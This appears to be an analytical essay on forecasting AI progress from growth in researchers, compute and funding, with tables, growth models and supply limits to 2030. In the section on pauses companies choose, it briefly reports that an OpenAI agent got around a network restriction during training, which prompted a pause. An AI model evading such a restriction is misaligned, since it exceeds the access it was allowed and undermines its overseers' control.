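# Forecasting the pace of AI progress from growth in researchers, funding and compute, and the case for a brick wall

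## The argument from growing effort and the argument for a stall

Forecasters often predict progress in artificial intelligence (AI) from the growth of its inputs. AI companies employ more researchers, spend more money and use more computing power (compute) every year, so forecasters project these trends forward and estimate how fast AI systems should improve. Critics reply that a hard problem can hold up a field for years, however much anyone spends on it.

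Both views have had their seasons. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, The Japan Times (2024) summed up the optimists' reasoning as "simply a matter of resources", and reported a growing belief in Silicon Valley that breakthroughs from large models might be slowing down. In November 2026 the news ran the other way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic had made roughly two years' worth of progress in one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

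### Three arguments

The argument from growing effort runs as follows.

1. AI improves because people put two things into it: training compute, the computing power that produces a model, and research effort, which covers researchers, the compute they spend on trial runs, and AI systems that do research themselves.
2. These inputs are growing fast and will go on growing for some years.
3. Larger inputs produce more progress per year.
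4. So progress will speed up.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is less secure than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that each improvement takes more work to find than the last. On her account, the growth in human researchers and compute before AI systems began to help much was about enough to hold the pace of progress constant. If so, a faster pace needs inputs that grow faster than they did then.

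A different argument concerns thresholds.

1. Some underlying quantity, such as the reliability of each step in a task, improves gradually.
2. A system becomes useful for a given job only when that quantity passes a certain level.
3. So gradual improvement will look sudden to people who watch the jobs.

A system that gets each step of a twenty-step job right 90% of the time finishes the whole job without error about 12% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, that figure rises to about 82%. Success on whole jobs can therefore rise sharply even if the underlying improvement doesn't speed up.

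The argument for a stall has this form.

1. At some point, further progress depends on a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.
2. Some such problems have resisted for years while effort on them continued or grew.
3. Figures for researchers, money and compute do not reveal in advance how hard the problem is.
4. So AI progress may come close to a stop for a period of years.

This conclusion uses "may" where the other two use "will", so it can make a forecast of fast progress less likely but cannot refute it. All three conclusions could also come true in turn, with a few years of faster progress, then abilities that seem to appear suddenly, then a long halt. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) accepts a similar range of outcomes. He would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if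 the models of 2030 were better only in ordinary ways.

The two sides disagree mainly about who bears the burden of proof. Carlini compares the sceptic to someone who says that no tower, however tall, will reach the Moon. Physical laws support the claim about towers, but he knows of none that would stop language models. He still expects something fundamental to get in the way because, in his view, anything people scale up across many orders of magnitude runs into problems they did not foresee. He also wonders whether, once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, the doubter should have to explain why it would fail over the next three. Without a known law, the probability of a stall has to be estimated from how other hard problems have behaved.

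### The quantities in a forecast

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. In pretraining, the first phase, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text or computer program, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct piece more likely.

Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the usual score for this phase. It measures how badly the model predicts text or code it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers compute it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1 (in natural logarithms). At one in four, the loss is about 1.4.

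After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. They give the model hard problems with checkable answers and let it write out its reasoning at length. They then adjust its parameters to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely and the kind that didn't less likely. Carlini describes the training of r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, this way. The method suits mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

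Algorithmic efficiency doubles when better methods halve the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer one simple measure of it, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. By 2026 that time had fallen by a factor of 700, so efficiency had grown about 2.5-fold a year. They caution that a fuller account would also cover what models can do beyond prediction and how gains depend on the scale of training.

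Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold.

Forecasters rely heavily on two scores to measure the results of all this. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To calculate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks and then gives models the same tasks. A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may need only minutes. Some charts use 80% success instead, which gives a shorter horizon.

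Tasks that a program can mark are tidier than most real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons therefore overstate what AI systems can do on the job. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence about a trend, but it is a good reason not to assume that an AI system with a one-week horizon can take over a week of somebody's job.

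The other score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which condenses results on nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. A model earns a higher score by doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. A statistical procedure estimates both together, so Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same test. For a companion index of mathematics results, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a procedure of this type:

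p = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, it rises to 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, and to 88% if it does so by two. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the scale has no natural zero, we can measure progress in points per year but not as a percentage, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable."

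### What "accelerate" can mean

People who say AI progress is accelerating may mean only that the yearly gain is getting larger in fixed units, such as hours of time horizon or points of ECI. Or they may mean that the exponential growth rate has risen, so the quantity doubles in less time. The table shows a hypothetical time horizon that doubles every year.

| Year | Time horizon | Gain over the year | Growth over the year | Doublings so far |
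|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 100% | 4 |

The horizon doubled each year, so its growth rate was constant and its history is a straight line when counted in doublings. The yearly gain in hours still rose, from one to eight. The growth rate would have risen in the last year only if the horizon had ended above 16 hours.

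ECI seems to behave more like the number of doublings in METR's time horizon than like the horizon in hours. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before fitting trends, because this makes progress roughly linear, but it uses ECI without transforming it. A faster rise in ECI therefore probably goes with a shorter doubling time for the horizon. The two sped up within months of each other. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and it dates a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon to October 2024.

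The pace of progress can also increase once and then hold steady. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictions overall came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so it was unclear whether the pace had shifted once or was still rising. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI warns that the other three lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

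Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim, that progress keeps speeding up even if human researchers and compute stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Here, it is the percentage change in the yearly addition to algorithmic efficiency when efficiency rises by 1% and human researchers and compute stay fixed. It has to include every effect of the higher efficiency, both how past discoveries change the difficulty of the next ones and how much extra research better AI systems can do. If the yearly addition rises by more than 1%, growth speeds up by itself. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth stays exponential, and if it rises by less, the growth rate falls toward zero.

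If efficiency is growing at 40% a year, then once it has doubled, its growth rate will be about 57% a year with an elasticity of 1.5, or about 28% with an elasticity of 0.5.

Scores on Anthropic's in-house version of ECI have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, as The Indian Express reports. That is more gain per year, and probably faster exponential growth as well. The scores alone cannot show whether the acceleration would survive a freeze on hiring and compute. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 put the feedback below the self-sustaining level, though strengthening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,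 so outsiders cannot check METR's judgment closely.

### What "wall" can mean

Some people who speak of a wall mean diminishing returns, where each gain takes more resources than the last. Carlini imagines a future in which spending ten times as much on training produces a model only slightly better than its predecessor. Diminishing returns are normal in research. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, stable growth has taken ever more research effort. Progress in such a field slows if effort stops growing fast enough, but it need not stop.

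Progress could also stall because inputs run short. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* raised the best-known case, the finite amount of written language available for training. Compute, electricity and money can run short too, and a shortage of one input can make the others less useful. For example, if AI systems can only test their research ideas by running large experiments, cleverer systems will add little without more compute for those experiments. Carlini's cautionary example is the American space programme, whose funding grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. Its share of government spending then halved within five years, and for five decades after 1972 nobody walked on the Moon. The example shows how a forecast that extends a funding curve can go wrong, but because effort fell, it is a poor example of a problem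 that defeats growing effort.

*But won't we run out of data*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book on superintelligence, argues that shortages will delay AI companies only until they find more efficient methods. Such methods must be possible, it reasons, because humans learn from far less data than AI systems do and run on about 100 watts. That inference is sound, but it doesn't tell us when anyone will find these methods. If a data shortage lasted ten years because nobody could find a more efficient method, the problem would have become a missing idea rather than a lack of data.

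AI progress would hit a brick wall in the strict sense if it depended on an idea that nobody had yet had. Landymore reports in *Racing to a Red Light* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told The Guardian "there is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning a difficulty that nobody foresees and nobody solves quickly. More money would pay for more attempts at such a problem, but it wouldn't guarantee that any of them worked. Computing met a limit of this kind with vacuum tubes. Nobody could have packed a million of them into a square inch, whatever the budget, but Carlini recalls that the transistor all but removed the limit.

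Finally, an apparent stall may come from the test itself. Once the best model scores 98% on a benchmark, later models can gain at most two points, so the curve flattens even if their abilities keep improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Someone who looks only at checkable tasks could therefore miss a real stall in work that calls for judgment.

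### The order of the steps

To give each of the three arguments proper weight, a forecaster has to consider them in a particular order, because most steps use a result from an earlier one.

1. Measure how fast researchers, money and compute are growing, and how long each can keep growing.
2. Convert that growth into progress, by estimating how much algorithmic efficiency a given rise in research effort buys.
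3. Add the research that AI systems do, and check whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.
4. Allow for thresholds at which gradual gains turn into sudden changes in what people can use AI for.
5. Put a probability on a long stall, using the time that hard problems have taken in other fields.
6. Compare that probability with the record of past claims that AI had hit a wall.
7. Combine the results into a range of outcomes with odds attached.

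## Measuring the growth of researchers, money and compute, and how long it can last

AI companies publish little about their research inputs, so forecasters estimate them from staff counts, chip sales, company accounts and press reports. They usually estimate that laboratory staff grows by a factor of two to three each year and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. Both figures are averages over the boom that followed ChatGPT. Chip growth and hiring at OpenAI have since slowed, so a forecaster who extends these averages to 2030 will probably overestimate growth.

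### Staff and researchers

Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of headcount growth, one for the leading laboratories from 2023 to 2025 and the other for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. In both, headcount grows by a factor of two to three each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a growth rate of 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, with a range from 0.64 to 1.15. This means that staff multiply by e^0.86, or about 2.4, each year, with a range from 1.9 to 3.2. Logarithmic rates can be added across years, so two years at 0.86 make 1.72, which is growth by a factor of about 5.6.

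Staff growth varies by company and period. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts annual growth at 2.4 times for Anthropic, 2 for OpenAI and 1.4 for Google DeepMind. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, and Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 in 2023, according to The Information. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), OpenAI had about 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to reach roughly 8,000 by the end of the year. If it meets that plan, its staff will have grown about 2.2 times a year since late 2023, but only 1.8 times in 2026.

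Many of these employees don't do research. The staff counts in Epoch AI's *AI companies* cover full-time, permanent employees, which at OpenAI includes many people in support roles. Google's count covers only its main AI division, so the companies aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI also studied job advertisements and found growth concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Advertisements show only which posts a company wants to fill, but if these roles are growing faster than research roles, growth in total headcount overstates growth in researchers.

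A headcount also treats all researchers as equal. Tadepalli objects that if research labour added up, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Fast growth makes a workforce less experienced, too. If a company doubles its staff every year, at least half its people have been there for less than a year. Nobody has a good measure of how the average quality of researchers has changed, so most forecasts leave it out.

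### Chips, training runs and experiments

Epoch AI estimates the stock of AI chips from financial reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many simple 8-bit calculations per second. In January 2026 it estimated that the stock, measured this way, had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). Stanford's AI Index put the stock at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents by then, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*.

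Newer figures are lower. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s, at roughly sixfold, and that one exceptional year raises the 3.3 average a good deal. The whole stock grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

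Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and sales may just have dipped between two generations of Nvidia chips. There is also evidence against a slowdown, since Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's own chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. One quarter from one supplier isn't enough to show whether overall growth is slowing, and 2.5 or 2.6 is the best current figure for the field.

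Chips, like researchers, differ in quality. Epoch AI has also estimated how many requests the world's AI chips could serve at once if they were all running AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that each request in the calculation carries 262,000 tokens (small pieces of text) that the system has already stored and about 1,000 new ones. Besides raw calculation, the result therefore depends on memory and the speed of data transfer, and Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips are much better at both. The capacity is theoretical, and when Epoch AI ran an actual model on one type of Blackwell chip, the chip managed about half of the calculated output. The figure of 2.6 is probably the better guide for trial training runs, while 4.6 matters more for AI systems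 that work as researchers.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI. This is faster than the stock of chips has grown. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, gives Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth for leading models since 2018. Each year, more chips per cluster multiplied compute by 1.7, longer runs by 1.5 and faster chips by 1.4. Together these make about 3.6, somewhat less than the headline rate. The trend is hard to sustain because runs can't keep getting longer. A three-month run that grew by half each year would take nearly two years after five years, and its methods would be out of date before it finished. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain,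 so outsiders can't be sure that fivefold growth has continued.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the open model family OLMo 3. "Experimental" compute here includes all training that didn't directly shape a released product. There is no public time series for experimental compute, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that it grows about as fast as the total stock of chips. If a company moved chips from experiments to paying customers, its research compute could grow more slowly than its stock of chips, and outsiders wouldn't see the difference.

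### Money

The broadest measure is capital spending by the large cloud companies, which Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put at nearly $700 billion for the year. Part of that pays for data centre leases and power contracts that will provide capacity only later, so a jump in capital spending affects research only after a delay.

Spending by the laboratories is closer to what a forecaster needs. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* estimated that OpenAI's cloud bill was on course to exceed $15 billion in 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

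Anthropic's share prospectus, public since 26 October 2026, allows a check on the first of these. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier. But this includes the chips that serve customers as well as those that train models, so it isn't a measure of research spending, and fast-growing sales can raise it even if research grows more slowly.

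The accounts also show how far off good outside estimates can be. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion (70%) on compute. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives the actual figures as $12.65 billion and $7.33 billion (58%). The estimate was close on compute but more than $2 billion too low on everything else.

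### One company or the whole field

A single laboratory can outgrow the field by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A laboratory that started with 10% of the world's chips and grew fourfold a year, while the stock grew 2.6 times a year, would have 36% after three years and 86% after five. After that, it could grow hardly any faster than the world's supply. Hiring works in much the same way, because a researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic adds to Anthropic's headcount but not to the field's.

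Figures for the leading laboratories are better for forecasting the best models over the next year or two, because those laboratories train them. The field's growth sets the limit in forecasts that run to 2030 or beyond.

### Combining the inputs

To get one growth rate for research effort, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

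Here g_R is the logarithmic growth rate of research effort. The three terms on the right represent human researchers (L), experimental compute (E) and the compute that runs AI systems as researchers (K). For each input, g is its growth rate and S is its share of spending, and the shares add up to 1.

Economics has a standard argument for using spending shares as weights. Suppose a laboratory spends twice as much on compute as on salaries. If an extra dollar of salaries bought more research than an extra dollar of compute, the laboratory should hire more people and rent fewer chips until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research. At that point, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff and adds twice as much research, so compute should get twice the weight. The argument assumes that managers know how much research an extra chip or researcher would add. If they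 don't, the shares reflect only what they believe.

By an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If we leave out AI systems as researchers for now, compute gets the other two thirds. With staff growing 2.4 times a year and chips 3.3 times:

g_R = 1/3 × ln 2.4 + 2/3 × ln 3.3 = 0.29 + 0.80 = 1.09

Since e^1.09 is about 3, research effort triples every year. The next table repeats the calculation with the same weights but different inputs.

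| Inputs | Staff growth per year | Compute growth per year | Logarithmic rate | Growth in effort per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages since 2022 | 2.4× | 3.3× | 1.09 | 3.0× |
| Same staff growth, world chip stock to mid-2026 | 2.4× | 2.6× | 0.93 | 2.5× |
| OpenAI's hiring plan for 2026, world chip stock to mid-2026 | 1.8× | 2.6× | 0.83 | 2.3× |
| Anthropic's staff and compute spending | 2.4× | 4.0× | 1.22 | 3.4× |
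| Same staff growth, chips measured by agent capacity | 2.4× | 4.6× | 1.31 | 3.7× |

The growth rates affect the result more than the weights do. If we give compute 58% of the weight, as in Anthropic's accounts for 2025, and staff the rest, the first row falls only from 3.0 to 2.9. Choosing a different measure of compute moves the result from 2.5 to 3.7.

Fixed weights are reasonable for a year or two, but over a decade they could overstate how fast effort grows, because a shortage of researchers would make extra compute less useful.

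The alternative is to start from total research spending and subtract the growth in prices. Suppose spending triples in a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.10, and wages rise 10%, a rate of about 0.10. According to Heffernan, the computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023, so the price of compute falls at a rate of 0.40. With a weight of two thirds on compute and one third on wages, prices overall fall at a rate of about 0.23. Research effort therefore grows at a rate of 1.33, or by a factor of 3.8 a year, compared with a factor of 3 if spending is not corrected for prices.

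The weak point of this method is the price index. New chips offer more computing per dollar, but laboratories rent many older ones, and rents rise in a shortage. *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, covers why an H100 was worth more then than three years earlier. A laboratory that renews its leases at higher rents could spend more without getting any more compute. Cunningham and colleagues say that no existing index suits AI research. I would therefore trust counts of chips and people over spending adjusted by a price index, at least until the companies publish better accounts.

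### An early forecast that compute growth would slow

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that the growth of training compute would soon slow and suggested that the slowdown might already have begun. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model of 2012. CSET argued that this growth couldn't last because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large runs caused congestion between processors. It thought the industry would almost certainly be unable to solve all three problems well enough to keep up the pace.

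A 600,000-fold increase over eight years is about 5.3 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that growth since 2020 has been five times a year, so by this measure it has hardly slowed.

CSET correctly predicted that training would become very expensive, but it underestimated how much investors and customers would pay. It also judged each obstacle by the prices and production levels of its time, which changed once ChatGPT showed how much there was to gain. Forecasters who now name a year in which money or chips will run out could make the same mistake. Still, one failed forecast doesn't show that there are no limits, because much of the industry's response can't be repeated.

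### Supply limits to 2030

One of those was the switch of chip production from video games to AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could quickly turn that capacity over to AI. Now that AI uses so much of it, further growth needs new factories and new machines. Patel expects ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest chip patterns, to be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030.

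Memory is a nearer problem. Its share of the component cost of AI chips had grown to almost two thirds by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Patel expects an enormous shortage. Gains from better designs may also shrink. Epoch AI calculates that one GB300, a Blackwell chip, can serve eight times as many agent requests as the previous generation's H200, while the next platform, Vera Rubin, improves on Blackwell by a factor of only about 2.2.

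Construction already under way will keep the supply of compute growing in the short run. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) reported that hundreds of large data centres were under construction and that the number of AI chips was on pace to grow tenfold by the end of 2028. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* points to a similar level. It projected that the stock of AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. The actual stock at the start of 2026 was smaller than this implied, but it was growing faster, at 2.6 times a year. At that rate it would still pass 100 million around the end of 2027.

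AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. According to Heffernan, chips become about 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year, so if computing power grows 2.6 times a year, demand for electricity nearly doubles annually. It would reach about 57 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 216 at the end of 2028 and more than 800 at the end of 2030, which is more than 27 times New York State's peak demand. Building that much supply in five years would be extraordinary. Patel argues that expanding power in the United States will not be a problem. He may be right for the next few years, but by 2030 either chip efficiency will have to improve much faster or the growth of compute will have to slow.

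Money has been less of a constraint than it looked. According to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as those of any company their size ever have. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which covered its compute bill of nearly $10 billion, and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

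Growth in spending looks harder to fund over the longer term. Thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments for future compute at roughly $800 billion, about twelve times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The company can meet them only if its revenue keeps multiplying or investors make up the difference. If its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from $40 billion, it would reach $640 billion a year in late 2028, almost as much as the largest cloud companies together planned to invest in 2026. The cloud companies' combined capital spending was itself on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep up the pace.

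If budgets stopped growing, compute would still increase, because better hardware provides more compute per dollar. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the past decade's growth in compute to better hardware, which contributed a factor of about 1.5 a year, and higher investment, which contributed 2.5. With flat spending, only the hardware factor would remain, so compute would grow much more slowly, but it wouldn't stop growing unless spending collapsed.

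Text is harder to forecast because both the amount models need and the amount that exists matter. Developers usually enlarge a model and its training text in equal proportion, so the text required grows with the square root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year, or 56 times as much after five years. The supply of human-written text doesn't grow nearly that fast. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training on data that models generate as they act in simulations and the real world. Cunningham and colleagues mention evidence that most improvements in algorithms have helped models get more out of the same data, which would also ease the shortage. Both arguments seem strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. In other fields, self-generated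 data may pass on a model's mistakes.

The supply of trained people sets a clearer limit. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* extrapolates staff growth from one set of Epoch AI figures, 1.7 times a year for OpenAI and 3 times for Anthropic. At those rates, OpenAI would employ 37,000 people and Anthropic 360,000 by 2030, and Anthropic would employ 9.4 million by 2033, more than the entire American technology industry. The post predicts no hard limit before 2033, and there may be none if "employee" includes everyone from sales staff to electricians. But researchers take years to train, and the laboratories are competing for the same few. Growth of two to three times a year in skilled researchers probably can't last much beyond 2028, and OpenAI's planned growth for 2026 is already below that range.

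### Limits that companies choose

OpenAI also paused some of its own training in 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, one of its agents got around a network restriction during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

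The usual input figures would not show such pauses, because the company keeps receiving chips and paying staff even though less research gets done. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and the loss is smaller if researchers turn to other work in the meantime. When the pause ends, the company has at least as many chips as before, so the pause delays progress by roughly its own length, whereas a shortage of memory or power lowers the growth rate for as long as the shortage lasts.

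Longer pauses would need cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down, but thezvi reads the company's prospectus to mean that it won't slow down alone. A company that pauses while its rivals continue loses customers and the money to buy chips, so I expect unilateral pauses to stay short. An agreement between companies or governments could hold inputs down for years, but trends in chips and hiring wouldn't help predict one.

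### A projection

The next table shows what happens to research effort if supply limits tighten gradually. The growth rates are my own rough judgments, starting near the latest figures and falling as memory, power and finance become harder to expand. As before, I give staff a third of the weight and compute two thirds, and I don't count the work of AI systems.

| Year | Staff growth | Compute growth | Growth in effort | Effort relative to 2026 | If effort tripled every year |
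|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.8× | 2.5× | 2.2× | 2.2 | 3 |
| 2028 | 1.6× | 2.0× | 1.9× | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2029 | 1.4× | 1.7× | 1.6× | 6.6 | 27 |
| 2030 | 1.3× | 1.5× | 1.4× | 9.5 | 81 |

Even this slower path requires about 230 gigawatts by the end of 2030, nearly eight times the level of late 2025. Effort grows almost tenfold in four years, but its growth rate falls every year. A forecaster who assumed that effort would triple every year would predict more than eight times as much effort at the end of those four years.

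## Converting research effort into progress

Economists use a standard model to weigh the growth of research effort against the rising difficulty of new discoveries. At recent growth rates, the model gives returns to research near 1, meaning each doubling of research effort has come with roughly one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If so, effort that triples every year only keeps the pace of progress constant. If effort stopped growing, the pace would halve in about 11 months. The figure of 1 is uncertain because estimates of how fast AI methods improve range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

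### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain technological growth. In the form that Tadepalli applies to AI, it is a single equation:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, dA/dt is how fast efficiency rises, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly improvement responds to extra research effort. With λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the improvement. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort produces only 41% more improvement, because researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.

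The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, constant research effort would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, A drops out of the equation and constant effort would add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

Forecasters want the percentage growth rate, so we divide both sides by A:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

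More effort raises this rate and past progress lowers it. To see how the rate changes over time, we take logarithms and differentiate:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

The first term is the push from growing effort, and the second is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. If efficiency grows so fast that the drag exceeds the push, its growth rate falls, and if efficiency grows too slowly, the rate rises. When effort grows steadily, the two terms therefore move into balance. The left side is then zero, which gives

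g_A / g_R = λ / β

This ratio is the returns to research. We can calculate it from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

In balance, the pace of progress depends on how fast effort grows, not on how much there is. If a laboratory triples its effort every year and the returns are 1, it does 81 times as much research in the fifth year as in the first but gets the same threefold improvement. This fits Cotra's view that growing inputs had only held the pace constant.

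A single jump in effort raises the pace of progress only temporarily. If the same laboratory multiplied its effort by ten overnight and then went back to tripling it each year, progress would at first be ten times as fast (with λ = 1). But this would use up easy discoveries sooner, and the pace would fall back to where it was. Efficiency would end up ten times higher than without the jump, a lead of about two years.

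### Research productivity in other fields

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb investigated this question by measuring research productivity, the percentage growth each researcher produces. They divided a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

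Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. To keep up that pace, the industry came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in crop yields, in medicine and across samples of individual companies.

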